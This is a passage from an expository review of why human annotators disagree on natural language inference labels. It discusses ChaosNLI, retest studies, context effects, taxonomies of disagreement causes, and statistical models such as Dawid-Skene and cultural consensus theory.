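| Items on which both panels had the same majority label | 94% | 86% | 97% |

The last two rows come from a second round, in which Nie and colleagues gave 200 items from each set to 100 people who had not worked on the first round. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.06 between a 50–50 split and a 57–43 split. The panels differed by about as much as two random samples of 100 people from the same population would.

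However, the two panels had different majority labels for 14% of the MNLI items, presumably those with nearly even splits. For such items, a hundred votes give a good estimate of the split but not a dependable gold label.

For some items, the disagreement mostly disappeared with more votes. On the headphones pair, 93 of the hundred annotators chose neutral. In an MNLI pair, someone sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols, and the hypothesis is that he saw Adrin preparing to fire. Three of the original five annotators chose neutral, but 94 of the later hundred chose entailment. The parachute pair also began with a three-to-two vote but ended evenly split, so a three-to-two vote is weak evidence of whether an item is really contested.

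Luck may not be the only reason for the reversals. The number of MNLI items with entailment as the majority label rose from 513 to 741, while the number with neutral fell from 721 to 583. Nie and colleagues suspect that MNLI's variety of genres is involved, but leave the question to future work. The original five votes also included one from the person who wrote the hypothesis, and the original annotators had not gone through the same training as the new ones. The two panels of 100 matched closely, but the same researchers recruited, trained and screened both in the same way. Annotators given different instructions might divide differently.

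### What the selected items can show

Nie and colleagues chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of five annotators had agreed, so the share of labels overturned among them does not show how often gold labels fail in general. These items make up about 15% of the SNLI development set and 16% of MNLI's. The overturned labels are 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, although nobody knows how many more would change if the remaining items also had 100 votes. The abductive items were not filtered this way, and most show either strong agreement or strong disagreement.

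In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI items of the kind they left out, those on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, about that of a 94–6 split, compared with 0.80 for the selected SNLI items, about that of a 76–24 split. Most of the remaining disagreement on the pilot items could be slips, since screened annotators also strayed from the consensus on about 8% of the clear examples. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) intended to use 12 MNLI items with unanimous original labels for quality control, but found that new annotators varied on these as well. Twelve items are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that five matching votes do not guarantee a single answer.

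Selecting contested items can also create patterns that do not hold elsewhere. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) found somewhat more disagreement in ChaosNLI on hypotheses containing words such as "not", "most" or "only". A random item with such a word has higher entropy than a random item without one about 64% of the time. The difference was sensitive to errors by the program that identified the words. In a follow-up, *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi did not find the pattern in the full development sets of SNLI and MNLI, where items with those words had, if anything, very slightly more agreement. The full sets have only five votes per item, which makes the measure of disagreement coarser, but a coarser measure usually shrinks a difference without reversing it. Choi concludes that the original pattern probably depended on the selection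 of contested items.

### From "reproducible" to "not noise"

The matching panels rule out the chance selection of five voters as the cause of the split, but random answers can also produce matching panels. If everyone found the parachute pair a toss-up and picked an answer at random, every panel of 100 would split roughly 50–50. The same would happen if half the population firmly held each view. The label distributions and the distances between panels would look alike in both cases.

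Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking the same people twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had 16 people label 50 disputed items from each of four tasks, then repeat the work two weeks later. On inference items from MNLI, annotators repeated their own label 72.6% of the time, while two different annotators agreed 58.6% of the time. Annotators would repeat their own labels about 58.6% of the time if they chose at random with the whole group's odds, and 100% of the time if their views were fixed. The observed 72.6% is about a third of the way from 58.6% to 100%.

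So much of the variation on disputed items seems to occur within individuals. Some of it is probably inattention, as Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge. But if a sentence has two good readings, a careful person could also choose one and then, two weeks later, the other, so inconsistency does not prove error. With 16 annotators and 50 inference items, the exact proportion is uncertain.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators who could choose several labels for the same item chose only one in 83% of responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation lies between people who each have a clear view. The retest results complicate this conclusion, because a person's clear view can still change in two weeks. Few researchers check whether annotators' labels change over time. In an archive of more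 than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported a retest. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that very few of the people interviewed about their annotation work had measured such changes, and some seemed unaware that it was possible.

Even if panels match and individuals give stable answers, annotators could still share a mistake. ChaosNLI's screening makes misunderstandings of the labels less likely, since everyone had to show that they could apply the three labels to clear examples. But a particular sentence can still mislead many competent readers, like the one about pneumonia in Aroyo and Welty's data. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe their split pairs as "legitimate disagreements in semantic interpretations", but they base this on their own reading of the examples. Curve-fitting can show that a second group exists,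 but not whether its members are right. Showing that the group exists may be enough for Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's purpose, since they want models to make the inferences that people actually make, including common misreadings.

### Does more context help?

Disagreement may also arise because annotators have too little context. A pair of isolated sentences leaves out where, when and why something happened, and people may fill the gaps differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski considered this a fair objection to their results and ran a second experiment to test it.

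They took sentences from Wikipedia and made a hypothesis from each by replacing one word with a related one. They used 300 word pairs, divided equally among opposites, pairs in which one word is more general than the other, and pairs from the same category. They discarded replacements that a language model scored as unnatural. Annotators then judged the same inference with different amounts of text. At the word level, they saw only the two words, such as "boating" and "picnicking". At the sentence level, they saw the two sentences. At the paragraph level, the premise was the whole paragraph containing the original sentence.

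| Text shown | Variance of ratings | Gain from using a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Paragraph | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Variance rose at each step from words to sentences to paragraphs. The gain is the improvement in log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the unseen ratings, when a mixture replaces a single Gaussian. It roughly doubled between words and sentences but did not change significantly between sentences and paragraphs.

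In the boating example, people who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When people read about boating on a particular canal, in a passage that emphasised activities on the water, their judgments split into a larger group near contradiction and a smaller one near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people interpret isolated words using a conventional meaning that most of them share, but when they read a passage, they guess at the situation and the writer's intentions.

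Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory. Longer texts take more effort, and tired annotators would give more variable ratings even if they all understood the text alike. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore trust the better fit of a mixture model more, because random lapses should widen a distribution without splitting it in two. That is usually true, although tired annotators who leave the slider near its centre would also create a second peak.

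The variance within an item is also hard to interpret because rescaling gives every annotator's ratings the same total variance in each batch. If each batch contained only one level of context, the variance within an item shows the share of that total not explained by differences between items. This share would rise if paragraphs made people disagree more, but also if paragraphs made the items more alike, for instance by moving many of them towards neutral. The gain from a mixture largely avoids this problem because stretching or shrinking the scale affects both models equally. On that more trustworthy measure, giving a paragraph instead of a sentence made no difference.

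The paragraphs were also just the text surrounding each sentence on Wikipedia, and nobody chose them to answer the question that divided the annotators. A note saying how much riboflavin the adolescents ate might settle how to label Palomaki and colleagues' riboflavin sentence, but another paragraph about vitamins might not.

Research on other tasks gives mixed results. *Context Does Matter* (2024) reports that people who rated replies from a dialogue system generally agreed more when they saw more of the conversation. In *Why They Link* (2026), annotators judged why people include links in social media posts more accurately when they saw part of the surrounding thread. But in *Toxicity Detection* (2020), context made almost no difference to agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for annotators who saw a comment alone and 0.70 for those who also saw the comment it replied to and the title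 of the discussion.

In *ConStance* (2017), annotators judged what position a tweet took, and different groups saw different background information, such as the author's profile or previous political tweets. Agreement was higher within each group than across all the groups together, so context partly determined which answer people agreed on. A designer who shows everyone the same background may therefore get consensus on an answer that other background would have changed.

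Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured how unsure each annotator was separately from how far annotators differed, two effects that a simple measure of agreement combines. To do this, they had annotators mark a range on a scale instead of a point. The tasks were to rate how related two words are and how toxic a comment is, with 50 items each. Some annotators also saw an example sentence for each word, or the comment that came before. This context made individuals significantly less unsure on both tasks, but it did not bring their judgments closer together on average. Average disagreement rose by 2.1% for words and 3.5% for comments, though neither rise met the standard of significance that Chen and Zhang had set.

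### Looking at the picture

Because SNLI's premises are captions of photographs, researchers can also test whether disagreement persists when people see the photograph. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 SNLI items with the gold label neutral. Five people judged each hypothesis twice, first against the caption and later against the photograph. They explained each judgment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 6.

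Photographs did not reduce disagreement on average, although they show much that captions omit. Mean entropy was 0.47 bits for captions and 0.54 for photographs, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.15. With photographs, disagreement fell on 63 items, rose on 85 and stayed the same on 77. On 27 of those 77, all five people agreed on one label for the caption and a different one for the photograph, so the photograph could change the answer without causing disagreement.

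The photograph reduced disagreement more often than the average suggests. With captions, the annotators were unanimous on 105 items, so disagreement on these could not fall. It fell on 63 of the 120 items where it could, slightly more than half. The comparison is therefore affected by the choice of neutral items, which Riedler and colleagues used because pictures are especially likely to change such labels. Some of the increases and decreases would probably have occurred if people had judged the same caption twice, as the retest results of Abercrombie and colleagues suggest, but the experiment had no such control.

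The study had only 21 annotators. Most were non-native speakers of English, and three had also co-written the study. When Riedler and colleagues left out those three people's votes, the difference in entropy shrank from 0.07 to 0.002, which makes a real increase less likely but doesn't suggest a decrease.

Annotators' confidence stayed high even on divided items. When they split three to two, they rated their confidence at an average of 4.7 out of 6 for captions and 4.8 for photographs, compared with 5.4 on unanimous items in both versions. In one case, all five agreed that the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog" leaves open whether "A hunter is posing with his dog". After they saw the photograph, two still chose neutral. Two chose contradiction because the man was shooting, not posing, and one chose entailment because he was plainly out hunting.

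## Why do careful readers disagree about the same pair of sentences?

Annotators disagreed about what counts as posing in the hunting photograph, and a sharper picture would not have settled the question. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) distinguished ten causes of such disagreements. They grouped the causes by whether the disagreement starts in the text, the labels and guidelines, or the annotator, a division they took from Aroyo and Welty.

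One linguist developed the categories while sorting 400 ChaosNLI items, all from MNLI and each with 100 labels. That linguist and a second one then sorted 50 more, along with 60 MNLI items on which no label had received more than two of five votes. They agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69, with partial credit for overlapping answers) and did not need an eleventh category.

### Causes in the text

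Some disagreements are about what a word means. In one MNLI item, a speaker complains that a place, probably a stadium, isn't large enough, and adds that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the five original annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. The word "many" has no fixed cut-off. Forty thousand is a lot of people to have in one place, but it may not be many for a stadium, and the speaker plainly thinks it is too few. Readers seem to disagree in a similar way about the phrase "falling to safety" in the parachute pair.

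Other disagreements concern what a sentence suggests without stating. In one pair, the premise is that some of the most authentic papyrus is sold at the Pharaonic Village in Cairo, and the hypothesis is that authentic papyrus is sold nowhere else. "Some" normally suggests "not all", and a reader who accepts that suggestion will judge the hypothesis false. Linguists call such a suggestion an implicature, and a speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "Some students came. In fact, all came." A reader who doesn't rely on the suggestion will choose neutral. Two of the original annotators chose neutral, and three chose contradiction.

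Careful readers most often disagree because an inference is probable but not certain. In one example, someone says, "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. When 100 annotators judged whether this implies that Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. A nod usually means agreement, but Sir James may only be showing that he is listening.

Jiang and de Marneffe found two less common causes in the text. One is presupposition, something that a sentence takes for granted. The question "What changed?" presupposes that something did, so "Nothing changed" can look like a contradiction, although 76 of 100 annotators thought the question left the matter open. The other is damaged text, such as a premise consisting only of the words "profit rather".

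### Causes in the guidelines

MNLI cannot settle questions of reference the way Bowman and colleagues did, because its premises are not photo captions. One premise describes a monument that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built for her father, who had served as Mughal prime minister. The hypothesis is that her husband served as prime minister. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same prime minister, but neutral if the two men could have held the post at different times. Annotators split 45 for neutral, 31 for contradiction and 24 for entailment. The entailment votes are hardest to defend, and may come from people who noticed the same names in both sentences and read no further.

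Guidelines also rarely specify the time at which a hypothesis should be true. In one item, the premise is that the people who requested a product cannot restrict the timing of its release after it is issued. The hypothesis leaves out "after it is issued". It is therefore true once the product is issued, but the premise doesn't settle whether it was true before. This ambiguity caused little disagreement, as 90 of 100 annotators chose entailment.

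Some hypotheses are questions, which are neither true nor false, but annotators still had to label them. When they compared "Where is art?" with "What is the place of virtue?", 59 chose neutral and 40 contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that annotators relied on surface features, such as whether one sentence replaces a word with an unrelated one. No definition separates neutral from contradictory pairs of questions, so there is little point in asking which group was right.

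### Causes in the annotator

Annotators often accept a hypothesis that adds a small detail to the premise. One premise gives the percentage of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, yet 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. But only 7 accepted a hypothesis that added "all year round" to a statement about hiring windsurfing equipment, and only 32 accepted one that changed "current history" to "current American history". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook a detail more readily the further it is from the main point of the sentence. "All year round" changes the whole claim about windsurfing, while "said the report" is an afterthought.

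Annotators also tend to choose entailment when the two sentences share most of their words. In one pair, the premise is that something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, and the hypothesis is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. Sixty-eight annotators chose entailment, even though it isn't clear from the premise who finds it convincing.

Whether these annotators made mistakes depends partly on what the labels are for. Jiang and de Marneffe call both tendencies biases and point out that a program that checks summaries should not accept an invented source such as "said the report". By contrast, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that researchers often treat differences between annotators as noise when those differences can reflect reasonable variation in how people reason with language. A designer could settle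 many of these cases with a rule about added details, which suggests that it isn't always clear whether a disagreement comes from the annotators or the guidelines.

### How common the causes are

Probable inference was the only cause of disagreement for 29% of items in the first round of sorting and 28% in the second. Word meaning was the only cause for 17% in the first round and 29% in the second. That rise is mostly due to the method. An item could have several causes, but in the second round Jiang and de Marneffe kept only the causes that both linguists had chosen, so fewer items had more than one. Word meaning was a cause, alone or with others, for 27% of items in the first round and 32% in the second.

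The table covers the 450 items that had 100 labels. An item can appear in more than one row.

| Cause | Items | Share of these with at least 80 matching votes |
|---|---|---|
| Probable inference | 165 | 13% |
| Word meaning | 124 | 18% |
| Unclear reference | 75 | 15% |
| Added detail | 51 | 25% |
| Implicature | 24 | 13% |
| Damaged text | 22 | 23% |
| Question as hypothesis | 15 | 20% |
| Presupposition | 12 | 0% |
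| Time of evaluation | 12 | 25% |
| Shared words | 8 | 0% |

The last column shows that an item can be open to several readings and still produce strong agreement. For example, 82 of 100 annotators accepted that if technological advances come in waves, advances in electronics do too, although plenty of technology isn't electronic. High agreement may therefore mean only that most people thought of the same reading. The linguists found no cause for disagreement in 11 of the first 400 items, yet the most popular label on these received only 84 votes on average. Most of the other votes on such items may be mistakes.

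These frequencies describe contested items, since Jiang and de Marneffe chose items on which no more than three of the original five annotators had agreed. They also reflect what linguists thought might divide readers; the annotators had not explained their labels.

### Two meanings of a 60–40 split

Jiang and de Marneffe mainly argue that the same label distribution can arise in two different situations. Suppose that 60 of 100 people say a hypothesis follows from its premise and 40 say it does not. They may all understand the text in the same way and share the same uncertainty, as perhaps with Sir James's nod, which may leave everyone unsure what he thinks. Or they may have read the text in two ways, each group certain of its answer. For example, suppose a premise written in March says that a couple plan to marry "next December", and the hypothesis says that they plan to marry next year.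 Readers who take the phrase to mean December of next year will be sure that the hypothesis follows, while those who take it to mean the coming December will be sure that it doesn't.

As with the parachute pair, labels alone cannot distinguish these situations. If everyone thinks that Sir James is 60% likely to agree, and people choose labels in proportion to their beliefs, each label has a 0.6 chance of being "follows". Now suppose that 60% of the population reads "next December" as December of next year. The chance that a randomly chosen person answers "follows" is:

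0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

People who share a belief will split over the label only if they choose partly at random, as above, or apply different standards. Suppose everyone thinks Sir James is 80% likely to agree, but 60 people accept any inference that is at least 75% likely and 40 insist on 90%. The labels again split 60–40, although nobody's belief is 60%. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that for items like this one, the share of entailment labels can be taken as an individual's degree of belief. That is only right if people choose labels in proportion to their beliefs.

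Other kinds of evidence can separate the three cases. The table shows what each would predict in its purest form.

| | Same belief, random choice | Same belief, different standards | Different readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from 100 people | 60–40 | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| Chance that a person repeats their own label | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| How likely people think the hypothesis is | All about 60% | All about 80% | 60 people near 100%, 40 near 0% |
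| Labels after a rewrite that fixes the reading | Still 60–40 | Still 60–40 | Unanimous |

The 52% is the chance of choosing "follows" twice (0.36) plus the chance of choosing "does not follow" twice (0.16). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider provides the kind of evidence in the third row, so clearly separate peaks suggest different readings. With Chen and Zhang's method of asking for a range, people who share an uncertain belief should mark wide, overlapping ranges, while people with different readings should mark narrow ranges that are far apart.

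Anyone who uses the labels needs to know whether readers are unsure or disagree. If they are unsure about Sir James, it makes sense to treat his agreement as likely but unconfirmed. If they disagree about the wedding, it makes sense to ask which December the couple means, because no reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the wedding is next year. Many real items mix uncertainty and disagreement. In the item about the product release, readers who think of the time after release can be certain, while those who think of the time before have to estimate.

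Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, ran the test in the table's last row. They built a dataset of sentence pairs, about a third of which contain an ambiguity that affects the label. For each of these pairs, linguistics students and the researchers wrote a clearer version of the ambiguous sentence for each reading. In one example, nine people compared the premise "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" with the hypothesis that it was not hit. Seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. When the premise began with "I'm worried", all nine chose neutral, and when it began with "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose contradiction. Across the ambiguous pairs, agreement (kappa) rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after the sentences were rewritten.

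Different readings can therefore cause nearly all the disagreement on an item. We can't tell from this sample how often they do, because Liu and colleagues looked for ambiguous sentences and discarded many others.

Liu and colleagues also showed people the possible readings of each ambiguous sentence before they labelled the rewritten pairs. On average, 93.7% of people accepted every true reading. So even when two groups confidently give different labels, most of their members might accept the other group's reading if they saw it. Some people may have accepted readings out of politeness or because their standards were low, since people also accepted 46.7% of the deliberately inexact paraphrases mixed in with them. But the result suggests that people often choose a label without considering the alternative, and that their confidence in it is weak evidence that they would reject the other label.

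### The reasons that annotators give

Asking people why they chose a label is a more direct way to find out why they disagree. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* introduced LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations for 122 MNLI items. The explanations came from 48 native English speakers, with at least ten for each item. Annotators explained their own labels, whereas in many earlier datasets people had to defend a gold label someone else had chosen, even if they disagreed with it.

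The explanations mostly confirmed Jiang and de Marneffe's list of causes but added an important one, which is that readers often disagree about which part of a hypothesis to judge. In one premise, most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this position. Some annotators asked whether the following was very large, and one pointed out that "most" could mean two pundits out of three. Others took the following for granted and asked whether his position on air strikes was the reason for it. Linguists call the question a sentence is meant to answer its "question under discussion". Differences over this question appeared in 28 of the 122 items, making them the third most common cause.

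This new category replaced added detail and shared words, the two causes that Jiang and de Marneffe had attributed to the annotator. A person who accepts "said the report" may reasonably have taken the percentage of empty beds to be the main point, so a judgment that first looked careless can also reflect a choice about what the sentence is for.

For the 110 items that the linguists had already sorted, the causes of disagreement found in the explanations matched the linguists' causes poorly, with an alpha of 0.30. Some mismatch was inevitable because the list of categories had changed, but the poor match is still a reason for caution about inferring people's reasons from the sentences alone. Explanations have limits too, since people may construct a reason after choosing a label. The explanations also showed that in six responses, spread over three items, the annotator had misread the sentences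 and chosen a different label from the other annotators.

Annotators sometimes gave the same label for different reasons. In one item, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks so dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One person chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. Another chose it because someone who hates dead leaves probably loves summer. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe found 16 such items, about 13% of the total. In a label distribution, these two people appear to agree, although they understood the pair differently.

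Conversely, readers can mark the same words as important and still choose different labels. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation*, an earlier version of the same work, describes an item in which a manipulator devises a metaphor and the hypothesis is that he created "the simile". Three people marked the same two words, "metaphor" and "simile", and gave three different labels. One thought that every metaphor is a simile, another that the two are different, and the third that he could have created both.

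LiveNLI also lets a person choose more than one label and splits their vote equally among the labels they choose. The result is a 50–50 distribution whether ten people each choose both entailment and neutral, or five choose only entailment and five choose only neutral. Telling these cases apart requires the individual responses, but researchers usually publish the averaged distribution.

Annotators can choose the same label for different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They sorted the explanations in LiveNLI and VariErr into eight types. One type points out that the premise doesn't mention something, and another relies on knowledge of how the world usually works. VariErr has 500 MNLI items, with labels and explanations from the same four people. When all four agreed on a label, any two of their explanations were of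 the same type 76% of the time. For four frequent annotators in LiveNLI, the figure was 62%.

Hong and colleagues also found that people who reason in the same way usually give the same label, and that this holds more reliably than the reverse. The categories themselves partly explain this, since someone who points out that the premise doesn't mention something will nearly always choose neutral. One LiveNLI annotator did use that reason for contradiction, writing that "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic", but it did not support the label very well.

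### How much the logic of a sentence explains

If people disagree because they struggle with logic, they should disagree more on sentences that are logically harder. Choi tested this on the 3,113 ChaosNLI items from SNLI and MNLI by looking at monotonicity, the linguists' term for how words such as "not", "every" and "only" affect which inferences are safe. "Some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, so replacing "dogs" with a more general word is safe. "No dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals bark, but it does imply that no puppies bark, so here the safe replacement is a more specific word. With "most", neither replacement is generally safe.

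A reader who only checks whether the hypothesis describes the same situation in more general words will do well with "some" and badly with "no". Choi therefore used a program to sort hypotheses by whether they contained words that reverse or block the usual direction of inference. The four groups explained only 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in entropy between items. A model with 20 features, including counts of negations and quantifiers in both sentences, explained about 5% of the variation in items not used to fit it. Given one item with above-median entropy and one with below-median entropy, a similar model could identify the more contested one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

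The reasons for disagreement did not change much either. On 498 items with explanations, when the hypothesis contained one of these words, annotators were no more likely to cite a logical conflict or to make a mistake that they or others later recognised.

Formal logic probably explains little of the disagreement, but these results don't show exactly how little. All the items were already contested, which can make any relationship look weaker, and the program recognised words without working out the full sentence structure. Choi suggests that a better program might find more, or that ordinary readers may not use this kind of logic at all. The features also describe each sentence separately, whereas disagreement often depends on how the two sentences relate. The stadium hypothesis contains both a negation and "many", so Choi's program would flag it twice, but its annotators seem to have understood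 the negation and disagreed about whether 40,000 is many.

Chew and colleagues found much the same for simpler features of the text in VariErr. Sentence length and the number of shared words did not predict which labels would depart from the consensus. A negation in only one of the two sentences had a slight effect, which disappeared once they accounted for whether an item was ambiguous. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a departure. But they had identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations, so this result does little to explain what made them ambiguous.

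### Habits of individual annotators

Some people consistently favour certain labels. In VariErr, where everyone judged the same items, nearly 60% of one annotator's labels were neutral, compared with 44% of another's. If each had given one label per item, this difference alone would have made them disagree on about 15% of items. Such a gap could come from different standards for how probable an inference must be, as in the example with thresholds of 75% and 90%.

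People also prefer different ways of reasoning. Hong and colleagues found that one of the four frequent LiveNLI annotators relied on inferences from everyday knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. One might expect the annotator who did this most to find more entailments and contradictions, because everyday knowledge can fill gaps in the premise.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could recognise the four VariErr annotators from their labels and explanations. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and removed the part it shared with the sentence pair. They trained the program on responses to half the items and tested it on responses to the other half. Given a single response, the program identified the annotator about 57% of the time, compared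 with 25% for guessing. Given the average of 50 responses by the same person, it was right 96% of the time, because the subjects of the individual items tend to cancel out and the person's habits remain.

So the habits are real, but not all of them concern interpretation. Annotators differed in the length of their explanations and in how often they used the first person or words such as "might". A program can recognise someone's prose style even if everyone understands the sentences the same way. The differences in label use are better evidence that people read differently, though they come from very few people. Habits across hundreds of items are also compatible with the retest results of Abercrombie and colleagues, in which people often changed their answer to a particular item, because someone can choose neutral more often than others do without choosing it for the same items each time.

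Chew and colleagues found that departures from the consensus label in VariErr depended much more on the item than on the annotator. In their model, differences between items had a variance of 0.55, and differences between annotators had a variance of 0.09. They still concluded that VariErr fits a model of individual truths better than one of a single shared truth, mainly because of a later stage in which the annotators reviewed their own and each other's explanations. Some annotators were much stricter reviewers than others, and certain pairs accepted each other's explanations more often than expected from their general strictness.

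An annotator may review strictly without reading the sentences in a distinctive way. The 16 pairs in the analysis also included each annotator paired with themselves, so a tendency to approve one's own work would look like a shared interpretation. Chew and colleagues warn that even real alignment between people does not prove that several answers are true. Two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as counting shared words. Specialists and novices could also form two stable groups even if only the specialists were right.

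## How can a mistake be told from a valid minority judgment?

Golden questions and crowd-truth scores can help identify careless annotators, but careful annotators make mistakes too. A rare label from a careful annotator may be a mistake, or a good answer that few others thought of. The best-known statistical method for sorting right labels from wrong ones assumes that every item has one unknown correct answer, and estimates how reliably each annotator finds it.

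### Scoring annotators against a hidden answer

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, designed the method for patient records, in which observers may give different answers and nobody knows the true one. The model gives each annotator a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, which shows how often they choose each label when a given label is true. The method estimates these tables and the hidden answers together. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority labels, and counts how often each annotator departs from them. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for each item:

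P(answer is k, given the labels) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × …

Here πₖ is how common label k is overall, and each θ is the probability that an annotator would give the label they gave if k were the correct label. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing noticeably.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee label each of 20 hypotheses "follows" if it follows from its premise and "left open" if it doesn't have to. The majority labels ten hypotheses "follows" and ten "left open". Ana, Ben and Cal each disagree with the majority on one hypothesis of each kind. Dee is stricter, and chooses "left open" for six of the ten that the majority labels "follows".

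| | Chance of "left open" if the answer is "follows" | Chance of "left open" if the answer is "left open" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cal | 10% | 90% |
| Dee | 60% | 90% |

On the next item, Ana and Ben choose "follows" while Cal and Dee choose "left open". A vote would be tied, but with these error rates the odds of "follows" are:

(0.9/0.1) × (0.9/0.1) × (0.1/0.9) × (0.6/0.9) = 6

The model therefore gives an 86% probability that the hypothesis follows. Cal's label cancels Ana's, but Dee's has little weight because Dee so often says "left open" when the others don't. Giving Dee little weight is sensible if Dee is careless, though the calculation would be the same if Dee read more carefully than the others and wanted stronger evidence.

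The model also assumes that annotators make their errors independently and that an item affects their answers only through its true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. The pneumonia sentence in Aroyo and Welty's data breaks both assumptions, because its wording led twelve of fifteen people to the same answer, which the judges marked wrong. The model would count those twelve answers as independent evidence.

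Dawid and Skene's model also cannot represent an item with two right answers. If a hundred annotators are each right 80% of the time and split 55 to 45, the ten-vote margin gives odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, in favour of the majority label. A split that even should be a warning, because annotators this accurate would normally divide about 80 to 20. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, point out that the model fails to reproduce the distribution of real ratings, and they add terms for item features, including difficulty.

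An earlier extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, makes the chance of a correct label depend on both the annotator's ability α and the item's easiness β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

When β is zero, everyone has a 50% chance of being right. GLAD can therefore account for the even split on the parachute pair only by treating the pair as an extremely hard item with one right answer. The same votes would also fit an item with two good answers, which the model doesn't allow.

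### Testing whether people share an answer key

When people in a village disagree about the name of a plant, a visiting anthropologist also has no answer key to show who is right. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed a method for such cases, now known as cultural consensus theory. It estimates how much each person knows from how often they agree with the others, then infers the answers by giving more weight to the people who know more.

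In the model, person i knows the answer to a question with probability Dᵢ, called their competence, and otherwise guesses among L options. Two people's answers match if both know the answer, or if they happen to coincide through guessing:

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

Correcting two people's match rate for guessing gives the product of their competences. With three or more people, there are enough products to work out each person's competence without knowing the correct answers. For example, suppose A and B match on 86% of true-or-false questions, A and C on 72.5%, and B and C on 70%. The products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40, so the competences are 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C.

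Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Its estimates of the students' competence correlated at 0.93 with their real scores, and it recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. On the question it got wrong, most students thought that the last name of the star of the film *Spartacus* was Burton. With only four students, two of whom did poorly, the method still recovered 37 answers.

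Unlike Dawid and Skene, Romney and colleagues check the assumption that everyone shares one answer key. If everyone does, a single factor, competence, should explain nearly all the pattern in who agrees with whom. For the students, the first factor was more than five times as large as the second. If there were instead two camps whose keys agreed on half the questions, and everyone knew their own camp's key perfectly, people would match on every question within a camp and on half between camps. After the correction for guessing, those rates become 1 and 0. No set of competences can produce both, because a rate of 1 within each camp requires everyone's competence to be 1, and then people in different camps should match on every question too. A second large factor would appear, and the model would not apply.

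The test could show that a group of annotators has split into camps, but it is less useful for a single disputed item. It covers a whole set of questions and assumes they are equally difficult, so a set could easily pass even if a few of its questions have two good answers. Passing also doesn't make the shared key true, as *Spartacus* shows.

How much that matters depends on the question. Romney and colleagues discuss a study in which Aguaruna people named varieties of manioc growing in their gardens. The Aguaruna name for a plant is whatever Aguaruna speakers call it, so their consensus can determine the correct name, but a consensus among students cannot change who starred in a film. NLI resembles the manioc question if the right label is what readers typically infer, and the film question if it is what they would be justified in inferring.

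### Asking annotators to judge the reasons

Votes leave out why people chose their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from valid variation by collecting annotators' reasons and later asking the same annotators whether those reasons made sense. They took 500 items at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, so all the items were already contested. The four annotators were Weber-Genzel and three master's students in computational linguistics. In the first round, they could give an item several labels, with a one-sentence explanation for each, or answer "I don't know". This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on it.

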